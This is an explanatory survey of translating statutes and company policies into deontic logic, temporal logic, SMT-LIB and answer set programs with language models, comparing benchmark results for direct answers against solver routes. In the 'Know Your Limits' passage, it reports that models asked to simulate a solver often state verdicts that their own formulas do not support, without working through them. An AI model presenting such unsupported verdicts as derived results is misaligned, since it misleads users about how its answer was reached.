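# Translating written norms into deontic and temporal logic with language models

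## What a norm says and what its formal version must keep

Statutes, contracts and company policies consist largely of norms: statements of what someone must, may or must not do, with their conditions and exceptions. Formalizing a norm means rewriting it in a logic or a programming language so that a computer can work out what it requires in a given case. Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, call this one of the most traditional goals of legal informatics, and list the choice of formal language and the method of translation among its unsolved problems. For decades people did this rewriting by hand, but language models can now write the first draft. Formalization by machine is called autoformalization.

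The product is the formal version of the text, a set of formulas or program rules. An insurer could test a claims decision against it, and a retailer could test the planned actions of an AI agent before any money moves. Whether either should rely on the result depends on whether the formal version is faithful, meaning that it gives the same verdicts as the text, correctly read, in every case. Take a rule that a retailer might give its staff, the refund rule for short:

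> A clerk must not issue a refund above 500 euros unless a manager has approved it. A clerk who issues one without approval must report it the same day.

### The parts of a norm

Short as it is, the rule has six parts, and a translator can lose any of them.

| Part | In the refund rule | What happens if the formal version loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer (who is under the duty) | a clerk | A manager who pays out 800 euros counts as a violator |
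| Action | issuing a refund | Merely entering a refund request may count as a breach |
| Condition | the refund is above 500 euros | A refund of 20 euros needs approval |
| Exception | a manager has approved it | An approved refund of 800 euros counts as a breach |
| Deadline | the same day | A report filed a month later counts as compliance |
| Duty on breach | reporting the unapproved refund | A clerk who stays silent breaks one duty instead of two |

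*The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, the central early figure in the modern logic of norms, has a similar list. It consists of a norm's character (must, may or must not), content, condition of application, authority, subject and occasion. Von Wright calls the bearer the subject and the action the content, and he treats deadlines as part of the occasion. The refund rule does not name its authority, which is whoever issued it, but the authority matters when a head-office policy and a branch policy conflict.

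Von Wright called character, content and condition the "norm-kernel" and built his formal logic for the kernel alone. That leaves out bearer and deadline, which translations also tend to lose in practice. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate part of an Australian consumer code for telecoms companies. In one of the worked examples given to the models, a provision addressed to "a Supplier" becomes a rule that doesn't mention the supplier: if there is a complaint and a resolution, informing the customer of the resolution is obligatory. The paper's expert-written version also puts a fifteen-day limit in the name of an atom (a basic statement that is true or false of a case), resolvable15Days(X). Neither choice causes harm while the code applies only to suppliers and a person works out the days, but a program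 can't calculate the deadline from that atom alone.

Deadlines also differ from prohibitions because a single act can satisfy them. In von Wright's example, a stranger must report to the police within a week of arriving, and one report on any day of that week is enough. The ban on unapproved refunds applies on every occasion, so a clerk who complies on Monday must still comply on Tuesday.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

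Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with these notions. It marks an action or state of affairs p as obligatory (O p), permitted (P p) or forbidden (F p). The usual links between the three, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces back as far as Ockham, are

F p = O ¬p

P p = ¬O ¬p

where ¬ means "not". To forbid a refund is to oblige the clerk not to issue it, and to permit one is to leave the clerk without a duty to refrain. The standard system adds that duties never conflict: nothing is obligatory together with its opposite. It does not add that whatever is obligatory happens. People break rules, and a formal version has to allow for it. If a programmer writes "clerks never issue unapproved refunds" as a plain fact, then a case in which a clerk did so contradicts the rule base, and classical logic derives anything at all from a contradiction.

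The link between prohibition and obligation is uncontroversial, but the one for permission is disputed. Von Wright once accepted it but came to think it a serious error. He argued that nobody can list all possible acts and that new ones keep appearing, so there are always many acts whose status an authority has never considered. Such acts are permitted only in the weak sense that no one has forbidden them. An act is strongly permitted if the authority has considered the matter and allowed the act, or if the permission follows from other norms it has issued.

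A refund of 300 euros is weakly permitted under the refund rule. An approved refund of 800 euros is harder to classify, because "unless a manager has approved it" may lift the ban or may grant a permission. The difference matters if the refund is on a gift card and head office now forbids all gift-card refunds. If approval only lifts the 500-euro ban, the gift-card ban still applies and the clerk must not pay. If approval grants a permission, that permission conflicts with the gift-card ban, and someone has to decide which prevails.

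*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) treats explicit permissions as exceptions that defeat a prohibition. (A defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it.) One of its examples, from Australia's consumer credit act, is structured much like the refund rule. No one may engage in credit activity without a licence, which the paper writes as a general prohibition plus a higher-ranking rule that permits the activity to licence holders. The paper also shows that if a "U-turn permitted" sign is written as an obligation that outranks the ban on U-turns, instead of as a permission, every driver at the lights is obliged to turn. Horner and colleagues got this mistake from a language model under an early version of their instructions, when it changed a rule that a supplier *may* close a complaint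 with the customer's consent into a rule that the supplier *must* close it. In the refund rule, the same mistake would force clerks to pay out whatever a manager had approved.

Norms also leave some acts unmentioned. An authority can add a norm permitting everything not forbidden, and von Wright saw no difficulty in that. The reverse default, forbidding everything not permitted, is inconsistent if it covers both acts and omissions. If the rules mention neither paying a refund nor withholding it, for example, both would be forbidden. The default is consistent if it covers only acts. A company that wants an AI agent to do only what its policy expressly allows is choosing this restricted default, and it has to write the default into the formal version because the policy may not state it.

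### Duties that arise from a breach

The second sentence of the refund rule applies only when someone has already broken the first. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it caused deontic logic more trouble than anything else in the rule. The classic puzzle, published by Roderick Chisholm in 1963, has four sentences. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. Nothing in this is contradictory, and no sentence follows from the others. With g for going and t for telling, the natural translation is

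O g,  O(g → t),  ¬g → O ¬t,  ¬g

The standard system derives O t from O g and O(g → t), and it derives O ¬t from the last two formulas. Jones then has two conflicting duties, which the system rules out. Moving the operators does not help. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from O g alone and adds nothing, and O(¬g → t) follows just as well. If the refund rule were formalized this way, the ban on unapproved refunds would by itself entail both a duty to report any that occur and a duty not to report them. If instead the second sentence becomes g → O t, it follows merely from the fact that Jones stays at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all logicians now agree that the standard system cannot express such duties, but they disagree about what to add.

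Governatori and colleagues use an ordered chain in which a is obligatory and, if a is not done, b becomes obligatory. Their example is an invoice payable within seven days, failing that with 5% interest, and failing that with 10%. A customer who pays the full sum plus 10% has broken two rules if each step is a separate rule, but has not broken the contract if the steps form a single chain. They consider the second reading legally correct. That reading looks wrong for the refund rule, because few retailers would call a clerk compliant who pays out 5,000 euros without approval and files a report by evening. The two texts have much the same grammar, so the translator has to know from outside the sentence whether the later duty is an acceptable substitute for the earlier one or a way of limiting the damage.

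### What solvers and model checkers do

A solver is a program that derives consequences from formulas or finds values that make them true. A rule-based solver takes rules and the facts of a case and returns conclusions, often with their derivations. If the rules are defeasible, it accepts a conclusion only if a rule supports it and every rule that supports the opposite either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule.

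An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles formulas that also contain numbers, which the 500-euro limit requires, and other data types. Most SMT solvers read a common input language maintained by the SMT-LIB initiative. *Basic Commands*, a guide to the solver Z3, lists three possible answers: "sat" if some assignment of values makes all the formulas true, "unsat" if none does, and "unknown" if the solver cannot determine which. After "sat", the user can request the values. To test a case, the user gives the solver the rule, the facts (800 euros, issued, no approval) and the statement that nobody broke the rule. "Unsat" then means that there was a breach. The same method can be used to search for loopholes. If the user asks for a case in which money is refunded without approval and no breach occurs, the solver may return ten refunds of 499 euros, provided the formulas can describe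 several refunds at once.

A model checker tests whether every possible run of a process satisfies a formula of temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". It takes in the formula and a description of the process's states and the steps between them, and returns a violating run if one exists. Given the workflow of a refund desk and the formula "whenever a clerk issues an unapproved refund, a report follows before the day ends", it might return a run in which the refund goes out at ten to six and the reporting form closes at six before anyone files a report.

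All of these programs work on the formal version, not the text. If someone has typed "500 or more" where the rule has "above 500", the program will report an unapproved refund of exactly 500 euros as a breach, and its derivation will be valid. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a less obvious case. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The program was written in Prolog, which treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it. This suits most legal exceptions, since the general rule stands until someone shows that an exception applies. But when nobody knows who the newborn's parents are, the program cannot prove that either one qualifies. It therefore concludes that neither does, takes the contrary as shown, and withholds the citizenship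 that the Act confers. The team avoided this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status, and only once both parents were known.

Sergot and colleagues drew the general lesson from mathematics, where theorems follow rigorously from axioms but there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". Forty years later, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* that rules drafted by language models from the EU's data protection regulation can likewise be logically consistent and still legally invalid. In the workshop volume of Borges and colleagues, a team formalizing German traffic law for self-driving cars calls this the congruence problem, meaning the question of whether the system's reading of a rule matches the legal reading.

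### From the Nationality Act to language models

Layman Allen, an American lawyer, proposed putting law into symbolic logic as a drafting aid in 1957. The British Nationality Act program was the first well-known attempt to do this for a large piece of legislation. In July and August 1983, a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into what the team estimated were 500 rules, without expert legal help. Much of the work was trial and error. The rules at first used "x is a parent of y", but under section 47 a later marriage can make a child legitimate, so the team had to change this to "x is a parent of y on date z" in every rule that mentioned parents. Once there were hundreds of rules, it was largely a matter of luck whether such a change was easy. Tiscornia (1995) reported later projects, most of them European, in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop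 at the ICLP 94 Conference*.

Encoding norms by hand has remained slow. Sadri's summer of encoding averaged roughly a page per working day. Horner and colleagues estimate that an experienced coder can encode 4 to 5 pages a day, with serious worries about burnout. They call the figure anecdotal but cite a 2025 experiment in support. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for statutes, describes a different problem in French agencies. Lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers turn it into code, often without ever going back to the statute, which leaves nobody to catch a misreading in the specification.

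From 2011, researchers tried to extract the rules with software that analysed grammar. According to Horner and colleagues, the most developed of these systems produced reasonable output, but it needed many rounds of adjustment, depended on the exact format of the input and saved little time overall. Machine learning did worse because there was too little training data. Language models removed the need for both the hand-built grammar and the large training set. In Horner and colleagues' own trial, language models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed, performed about as well as the grammar-based system.

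### From text to approved rule

The work now goes through much the same stages whether a person or a model does the drafting. The first is deciding whether the text is worth formalizing and in which formal language, and the second is cutting it into pieces. Horner and colleagues worked with provisions of four to five pages and found that formalizing long pieces lost detail, while very short pieces kept the model from reusing the same atom for the same thing. For each piece, the drafter then names the atoms and writes the rules.

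The next step is to check whether the solver accepts the syntax, whether test cases come out as expected, and whether the rules match the law. These are separate questions, and Nguyen and colleagues give them to different checkers. One AI agent drafts a scenario, a rule and a list of facts, and an ordinary program computes the verdict. Four more agents score the scenario, the form, the logic and the legal content from 0 to 100. Drafts go back with comments until their average score passes a threshold, initially 70, and then go to human reviewers. A draft that scored 10 for legal content and 95 for everything else would pass that initial threshold, so the human reviewers would have to catch the problem.

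The last step is approval by someone who can answer for both the interpretation of the text and the code. The *Catala* team wants lawyers to work with programmers from the start, reviewing each piece of code against the law during development, but does not expect them to write programs.

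## Deciding between a model's own answer and a solver

Suppose a retailer wants to know whether a clerk broke the refund rule. It can give a language model the rule and the facts and ask for a verdict. It can also have the model write the rule and the facts as a program, then run the program in a solver to get the verdict. Asking directly takes less work and needs no formal version, but people can read, test and reuse the program. Which method is right more often depends on how well models reason about duties in words and how often they write correct programs.

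### Reasoning about duties in words

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on very short inferences. The model is given a premise, such as "You are not required to attend the meeting", and a conclusion, such as "You are permitted not to attend", and must determine whether the conclusion follows. Eight of the eleven patterns of this kind also have an epistemic version, about knowledge, which replaces "obligatory" with "certain" and "permitted" with "possible" but keeps the same logical form. Another eight patterns have two premises, for example that all first-year students must submit assignments and that Mia is not a first-year student. It does not follow that Mia is permitted not to submit, because some other rule may require it.

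The team filled the patterns with content that agrees with common sense, content that contradicts it, and made-up words, then gave the resulting 2,080 problems to five models from 2024. GPT-4o, the best overall, solved 84% of the one-premise problems about duties and 94% of those about knowledge. With two premises, it solved 78% of the problems about duties and 63% of those about knowledge. Adding one solved example per pattern to the prompt raised its scores on duties to 97% with one premise and 92% with two, though the team suspects that the models were then partly matching sentence patterns. GPT-4o also showed a bias familiar from psychology. On one-premise problems about duties, it scored 94% when the content agreed with common sense and 72% when it did not.

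Some of the mistakes are inconsistencies. GPT-4o always accepted that what is not permitted is not obligatory, but accepted the equivalent step from "obligatory" to "permitted" only 57% of the time. The wording partly explains this, because some problems express permission as "you can choose to". GPT-4o did not infer that you can choose to take care of your health from the fact that you must, and many English speakers wouldn't either. Its errors are harder to excuse on the inference from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to", the least disputed link in deontic logic, where its accuracy fell from 72% to 32% when it had to reason step by step.

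A solver improves on a model's judgment only if its logic suits the text, and the standard system of deontic logic doesn't suit parts of this benchmark. In that system, if it is obligatory to mail a letter, it is obligatory to mail it or burn it, because "p" entails "p or q". Hardly anyone accepts this inference in ordinary life, and logicians have called it Ross's paradox since the 1940s. Ozeki and colleagues count rejecting it as the right answer. They also follow ordinary judgment on two patterns about permission: "you may travel to Japan or France" implies that you may travel to Japan, and "you may eat cake" does not imply that you may eat cake or cookies. The standard system gives the opposite answer on all three patterns, which make up 160 of the 640 one-premise problems about duties, so a solver running it would score 75%, nine points below GPT-4o without help. GPT-4o rejected the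 inference in Ross's paradox only 40% of the time unaided, but did so every time when the prompt contained solved examples, one of which was the letter example itself.

### What the word "must" does

A model has to recognise a duty before it can reason about one, and words such as "must" can mislead it. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences such as "I play with the boy's cars" and tested whether models classified them as deontic. GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences as deontic without the added word and 98% with it. For the other five models in the comparison, the share rose from 4% or less to between 54% and 96%. "Must" had the strongest effect and "have to" the weakest, while "must not" had about the same effect as "must". These words also affect people, but less. In a survey of 100 people, the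 average rating for obligation in everyday sentences rose from 1.9 to 3.3 on a scale up to 5, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

These figures probably overstate the problem. "I must play with the boy's cars" is grammatically deontic whether or not the duty is real, so "yes" is a defensible answer. When asked whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, although several other models still answered yes more often when the sentence contained "must". Park and colleagues also wrote 110 scenarios in which something keeps a person from meeting a commitment, such as a family emergency on the day of a volunteer shift. Adding "must" to these did not consistently change the models' answers about whether the duty still held.

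The remedy is a change to the prompt, with no retraining. The prompt includes two sentences that express a real obligation and two that do not, such as "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!", and tells the model to explain its reasoning. Across six models, the share of everyday sentences that the models judged obligatory fell from 88% to 28% on average, while the share for sentences about real duties stayed at 95%. With the examples but without the reasoning, the share for everyday sentences fell to 41%.

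A company policy mixes rules with advice, so the bias matters whether the model or a solver gives the answer. If a policy says that clerks should offer a gift card first, and the model translates this as an obligation, the solver will report every clerk who goes straight to a cash refund.

### Both routes on the same cases

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) compared direct answers with programs on longer and more realistic texts. It has 6,232 tasks from four domains in the United States: federal income tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law (5,314 of the tasks) and immigration appeals. Each task supplies the rules, and all except the housing tasks add the facts of a case. In one task, the model must work out the total a business-class passenger with four heavy bags has to pay, including the ticket ($1,166). In another, it must decide whether eviction cases in Michigan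 are first heard in municipal court (yes).

Models answered in three modes. In direct mode, they gave the answer in words. In zero-shot mode, they wrote a complete Prolog program for the rules and facts without being given an example, and a solver ran it. In few-shot mode, they were given example programs before writing their own. An amount counts as correct if it is within a dollar of the right one. Yes-or-no tasks are scored by macro-F1, on which guessing gets about 50. Macro-F1 weighs both answers equally, so a model gains nothing by always giving the more common one.

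Prolog can handle at least some of this work. The tax tasks in DeonticBench come from an older data set whose statute and cases people had encoded by hand, and *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes that encoding as solving the task perfectly. In DeonticBench, the model has to write a new encoding itself for every case.

The main results cover only the hard subsets, which contain between 28 and 80 tasks each. Two of the models tested gave these scores:

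| Model and mode | Tax owed (accuracy) | Baggage fees (accuracy) | Tax, yes or no (macro-F1) | Immigration (macro-F1) | Housing (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 15.9 | 28.4 | 54.0 | 71.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.1, zero-shot Prolog | 44.0 | 40.2 | 20.2 | 65.9 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.1, few-shot Prolog | 33.1 | 52.3 | 28.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 41.2 | 6.2 | 70.0 | 7.2 | 32.1 |
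| Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero-shot Prolog | 21.9 | 5.7 | 43.9 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, few-shot Prolog | 21.6 | 85.8 | 28.7 | 63.1 | 42.9 |

Neither route wins overall. On the amount of tax owed, GPT-5.1 did much better with Prolog and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much better without it. Both did better directly on yes-or-no questions about tax and better with Prolog on housing, where even the best scores are no higher than guessing. Worked examples took Claude from 6% to 86% on baggage fees and did nothing for it on tax. (Its 7.2 on immigration may be a matter of format, since the scoring treats unreadable answers as wrong.)

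The selection of the hard subsets biases the comparison against Prolog for the three models used to choose them. GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote two Prolog programs for every task. The team kept tasks on which at least one program failed, except those that reviewers judged ambiguous. This excluded any task that models got wrong in words but right in every Prolog program. Claude's 21.9 with Prolog against 41.2 without it therefore does not show that it generally handles tax better without a solver. GPT-5.1 was not used in the selection. Despite the bias, o3 and GPT-5.2 did better on tax owed with zero-shot Prolog than directly, at 44.4 against 33.5 and 27.6 against 20.7.

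Chance also affects the scores, because the hard subset for tax owed has 35 cases and each is worth almost three points. To estimate the uncertainty, Dou and colleagues drew 35 cases at random, allowing repeats, picked one of the model's four answers to each, and computed the score. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. GPT-5.1's interval runs from about 28 to 60 with zero-shot Prolog and from 6 to 29 when it answers directly, an overlap of about one point. Claude's intervals, 8 to 37 with Prolog and 26 to 57 directly, overlap by eleven points.

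### Wrong programs and crashes

A program that crashes does limited harm, because the user sees it has no answer and can try again or pass the case to a person. The user gets no such warning of a mistake like a mistyped refund limit, because the program still runs and returns a verdict.

In DeonticBench, a large share of the failures in every domain were of this silent kind. Prolog programs crashed more often than direct answering gave unreadable replies, but direct answering gave more wrong answers. The scoring counts a crash as an error, so a company that sends crashed cases to a person would find the solver more trustworthy than its score in the table suggests.

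Dou and colleagues also examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. For tax owed with zero-shot Prolog, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status, 35% were wrong rules, and the rest were arithmetic or threshold mistakes. None was a programming bug. In housing, more than 90% of the errors were wrong rules. Better code would not have fixed most of these errors, and more reasoning effort did not reliably help. They also trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the benchmark's reference programs. Training raised its few-shot score on baggage fees from 16% to as much as 60% but left its score on tax owed below 10%.

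### Letting the model look up the statute

Both routes in DeonticBench put the entire statute into the prompt. A follow-up from June 2026, *DAR* (Deontic Agentic Reasoning; Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), puts it in a file instead. The model works as an agent that searches the file with ordinary command-line tools and can run Python for calculations. Under the better of the two main agent set-ups, accuracy on the 35 hard tax cases rose from 30% to 60% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 54% to 69% for GPT-5.1. Some of the gain may come from Python rather than the searching. The study did not test Prolog. A different arrangement, in which one copy of the model hands out work to other copies, did far worse, with GPT-5.1 scoring 11%.

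The paper's headline claim, that agents help the strongest models and hurt open ones, does not hold for every open model. With agents, Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11% on these cases, but Qwen3.5-397B, the largest of the three Qwen3.5 models in the study, rose from 53% to 77%, the best result. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit. Under this set-up, the open models ran out of time in a quarter of their attempts across all domains, and the closed ones in under 2%, so some of the decline reflects slow responses.

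The starting scores matter more for choosing between a direct answer and a solver. Answering directly, GPT-5.1 got 54% of the hard tax cases right here and 16% in DeonticBench. A score of 54% would beat the 44% it got with Prolog. On baggage fees, GPT-5.1 got 86% here and 28% in DeonticBench, while GPT-5.2 got 2.5% here and 30% in DeonticBench. These gaps between the two studies are as large as the gaps between the routes, and the confidence intervals do not cover differences in set-up.

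### Writing the rules once

In DeonticBench, the model writes the rules again for every case and can make different mistakes each time. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, August 2026), a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, formalizes each policy once. For each query, a smaller model fills in a form with the facts, such as the route and the weight of each bag, without seeing the policy. A solver for answer set programming, a rule language that handles defaults and exceptions well, then computes the result.

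The three larger models scored between 94% and 100% on 300 baggage questions when they used a solver, but none scored above 38% when answering directly. The solver method also used about a tenth as much text per query, because the policy no longer had to be in the prompt, and it remained accurate when the team reworded the questions. On reworded tax questions, the solver method scored 24% to 29%, while the direct answers were never right.

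The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. The direct replies averaged 63 tokens (pieces of words) on baggage and 28 on tax, so these models wrote out little or no working. Opus 4.7 wrote the programs but never answered the questions directly. The paper also cites 40% as the best result for programs written case by case, but that figure comes from DeonticBench's hard subset, while the paper's own scores also cover easy questions.

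The tax results show the risk of writing the rules once. All four smaller models scored exactly 31%, and their scores were identical at each of three difficulty levels (58%, 28% and 7%). Models of such different strength are unlikely to misread the same facts, so the likely cause is gaps in the program, which the paper says some of its programs have. A gap recurs in every case it affects, but it needs fixing only once. Errors in the facts are more scattered. In one tax case, the smallest model copied $29,314 as $29,114, and this $200 slip led to an error of $1,956 in the solver's answer.

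On a workplace-conduct policy, the solver did not improve on the model's own answers, and both methods scored between 93% and 97%. The rules are one line each, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, and the hard part is deciding whether a message describes a violation. For example, the smallest model mistakenly flagged an HR reminder that vaping before meetings is against the rules.

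### Texts that leave things unsaid

A solver uses only what the formulas state, and contracts leave a lot unstated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues gave five models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and asked whether a statement followed from the clause, contradicted it, or did neither. They compared each model's direct answer, its answer after writing formulas and simulating the solver itself, and the Z3 solver's result on the model's formulas.

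The team had relabelled the data by the standards of strict logic, which should favour Z3. Yet Z3 was less accurate than the plain answer for four of the five models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 74.5% with Z3 and 63.1% without it. For every model, however, Z3 more than halved the most common error of the plain answers, which was marking a statement as following when the clause does not settle it. For Claude, this error fell from 20% of the examples to 4%.

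Claude got the best result, 83%, when it played the solver. But the team found that models in this role often report a verdict that the formulas do not support, without having worked through them. A user who sees formulas followed by a verdict would reasonably assume that the verdict came from the formulas. It is therefore better to run the formulas through a solver once they have been written.

### Conditions that favour each route

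Newer models have since overtaken those used in all of these comparisons. In June 2026, the newest model listed on the project page of Dou and colleagues was GPT-5.2. Later models have been tested on answering in words. In the original round of *LegalReasonBench*, a test on long legal matters from the company micro1, Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.6%, and no model met every criterion on any matter. That test has no solver route, so its results can't be used to decide whether a model's own answer or a solver is better now. Stronger models should write better programs as well as better answers, and the conditions below depend less on the model than the scores do.

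Formalizing is most useful when the same rules will decide many cases. The program only has to be written and checked once, and two similar cases get the same verdict if their facts are recorded correctly. Formalizing also helps when the answer depends on arithmetic or on trying out combinations, such as which two of four bags should travel free, and when the rules have layered exceptions. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested eleven models on applying large sets of rules in words, mostly with their reasoning modes switched off, and found them especially weak where a rule's application depends on an exception. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) found that exceptions within exceptions cause more trouble than plain rules, even in texts of the same length. A model translating the rules still has to get these exceptions right, but it does so once, with a reviewer checking, instead of again for every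 customer.

A model's direct answer is better for a single question, or when the rules are simple and the outcome depends on judgment. It is also better when nobody is available to check the program, because an unchecked program can be wrong in every case it decides. When the text relies heavily on shared understanding, a solver often cannot derive a conclusion from it. That is useful to a bank that would rather refer ten cases to a lawyer than wrongly clear one, but it is a problem for a help desk that has to answer everyone.

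The refund rule mostly suits a solver. A shop applies it every day, and the amount, the manager's approval and the time of the report are all in the payment system, so no model has to extract them. If managers give their approval by chat, though, a model has to decide whether "fine by me, but check the receipt first" counts as approval, and the solver will use the model's answer without checking it.

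## Choosing the formal language

The formal language a retailer chooses for the refund rule can change the verdict. Suppose a manager approved an 800-euro refund by phone, but nobody recorded the approval. A Prolog program that checks the payment records will report a breach, but an SMT solver using the same records cannot prove one because they don't rule out an approval. Formal languages also differ in how they handle permissions, exceptions, dates and sums, and language models write some formal languages more accurately than others.

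### The refund rule in four languages

In defeasible deontic logic, the refund rule becomes three rules and a ranking. Conditions go to the left of the arrow, [F], [P] and [O] are the deontic operators, a minus sign means "not", and ">" ranks one rule above another.

```
ban:     above500(X) ⇒ [F] issue(X)
permit:  above500(X), approved(X) ⇒ [P] issue(X)
report:  above500(X), issue(X), -approved(X) ⇒ [O] reportSameDay(X)
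permit > ban
```

An approved refund of 800 euros meets the conditions of both `ban` and `permit`, and the permission overrides the ban because it ranks higher. The exception can therefore stay separate from the ban. The complaint-closing clause that Horner and colleagues used has the same structure. One model's draft of that clause also listed the absence of all four exceptions as conditions of the ban, which Horner and colleagues marked as a fault because the permissions already cover the exceptions.

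The reporting duty is harder to get right. In this logic, "-approved(X)" needs proof like any other condition. If the records contain nothing about approval, the ban applies but the duty to report does not arise. The translator can add a rule that presumes no approval until someone shows one. The translator can instead make the breach itself the trigger ("issuing X is forbidden, and the clerk issued X"), as *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) does for a similar rule. But clerks would then also have to report a 20-euro refund that broke a ban on gift-card refunds, which the text does not require.

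SMT-LIB has no operators for duties. The translator defines what counts as a breach:

```
(declare-const amount Real)
(declare-const issued Bool)
(declare-const approved Bool)
(declare-const reported Bool)
(declare-const issue_day Int)
(declare-const report_day Int)
(define-fun ban_broken () Bool
  (and issued (> amount 500.0) (not approved)))
(define-fun duty_broken () Bool
  (and ban_broken
       (not (and reported (= report_day issue_day)))))
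```

Here the limit and the deadline are comparisons that the solver can calculate with. The permission is no longer represented. An approved refund just doesn't count as a breach, so nothing shows whether the approval would survive a later ban on gift-card refunds. If the records don't show whether the refund was approved, the solver can set approval to true or false. It returns "sat" when checking whether the case can be free of breaches, because it can set approval to true, and "sat" again when checking whether the case can contain a breach, because it can set approval to false. Together, the two results mean that the records don't settle whether there was a breach.

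Linear temporal logic describes sequences of events. G means "always", F means "eventually" (not "forbidden"), and "once" means "now or at some earlier point".

G(issue_large → once approved)

G(unapproved_issue → F report)

A clerk who reports the refund a year later satisfies the reporting formula, so "the same day" is lost. One repair is to add an event for the end of the day and require that the day does not end until the report is in:

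G(unapproved_issue → (¬day_end U report))

where U means "until". *A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications* (2021) uses a clock instead, with statements such as "time = m", and shows that the logic can then express intervals. Some temporal deontic logics build the deadline into the obligation. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes one in which O(α < ρ < δ) means that α creates a duty to do ρ before δ. With that operator the reporting duty is O(unapproved_issue < report < day_end).

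A less obvious flaw in the ban formula is that its atoms do not specify which refund they refer to, so one approval permits every large refund for the rest of the run. The translator needs separate atoms and a separate copy of the formula for each refund.

In answer set programming (ASP), two rules are enough. Prolog's version is nearly the same but writes "not" as "\\+".

```
breach(C,R) :- clerk(C), issued(C,R,_), amount(R,A),
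               A > 50000, not approved(R).
silent(C,R) :- breach(C,R), issued(C,R,D), not reported(C,R,D).
```

C is the clerk, R the refund and D the day. The amount is in cents because ASP solvers calculate with whole numbers. Only this version names the clerk, but one more atom would add the clerk to the others. The word "not" is negation as failure, the same default as in the British Nationality Act program, so the program treats an unrecorded approval as no approval. That suits a retailer that requires approvals to be on file, but not one that wants to discipline the clerk. ASP also has a stronger negation, written "-approved(R)", which holds only if the program can establish that there was no approval. With both, a program can distinguish a refusal from a missing record.

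### What each language keeps

| | Defeasible deontic logic | SMT-LIB | Linear temporal logic | Prolog or ASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Has its own operator | Only as the absence of a breach | Only as the absence of a breach | Only if the programmer adds an atom for it |
| Exception | A separate, higher-ranking rule | Part of the condition | Part of the condition | Part of the condition, after "not" |
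| Duty after a breach | A separate rule or an ordered chain | A second definition | A second formula | A second rule |
| Deadline | Hidden in an atom's name | Comparison of dates | Order of events, unless the model has a clock | Comparison of dates |
| Arithmetic | Another program must do it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unrecorded approval | The ban applies, but the reporting duty needs an extra rule | Left open | Counts as none | Counts as none |
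| Software | SPINdle, or an implementation in ASP | Z3 and other SMT solvers | Model checkers | Prolog systems, clingo |

*Compliance checking on first-order knowledge with conflicting and compensatory norms* (Robaldo, Batsakis et al., 2023) formalizes, for six reasoners, a rule similar to the refund rule. Under this rule, a licensee must not publish its evaluation of a product without the licensor's approval, and must remove anything it publishes without that approval. The original text allowed 24 hours for the removal, but the paper leaves out all references to time to keep the comparison simple.

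The example also shows how ranking rules forces a decision. The contract obliges a licensee commissioned to carry out an independent evaluation to publish the results, but does not specify what happens if the licensor refuses approval. Robaldo and colleagues ranked the duty to publish above the ban on publishing without approval, and said that this was their own addition. Without a ranking, defeasible deontic logic would accept neither conclusion, which would at least expose the gap. A plain Prolog program with one rule for each sentence would derive both that the licensee must publish and that it must not, and users might not notice the contradiction.

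SPINdle, the best-known reasoner for defeasible deontic logic, treats whole sentences as atoms, so another program has to copy every rule for every refund. Its free version also has no operator for duties that make up for a breach. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif describe a newer implementation in NLL2FR's *International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language into Formal Representations* (2025) that removes both limits by running the logic inside an answer set programming (ASP) solver. They argue that ASP's own way of resolving conflicts does not suit norms, and use ASP only to run the defeasible logic. Others write norms directly in ASP. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats a norm as a constraint that other rules can switch off, so that Chisholm's four sentences about Jones no longer contradict each other.

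### The dispute over temporal logic

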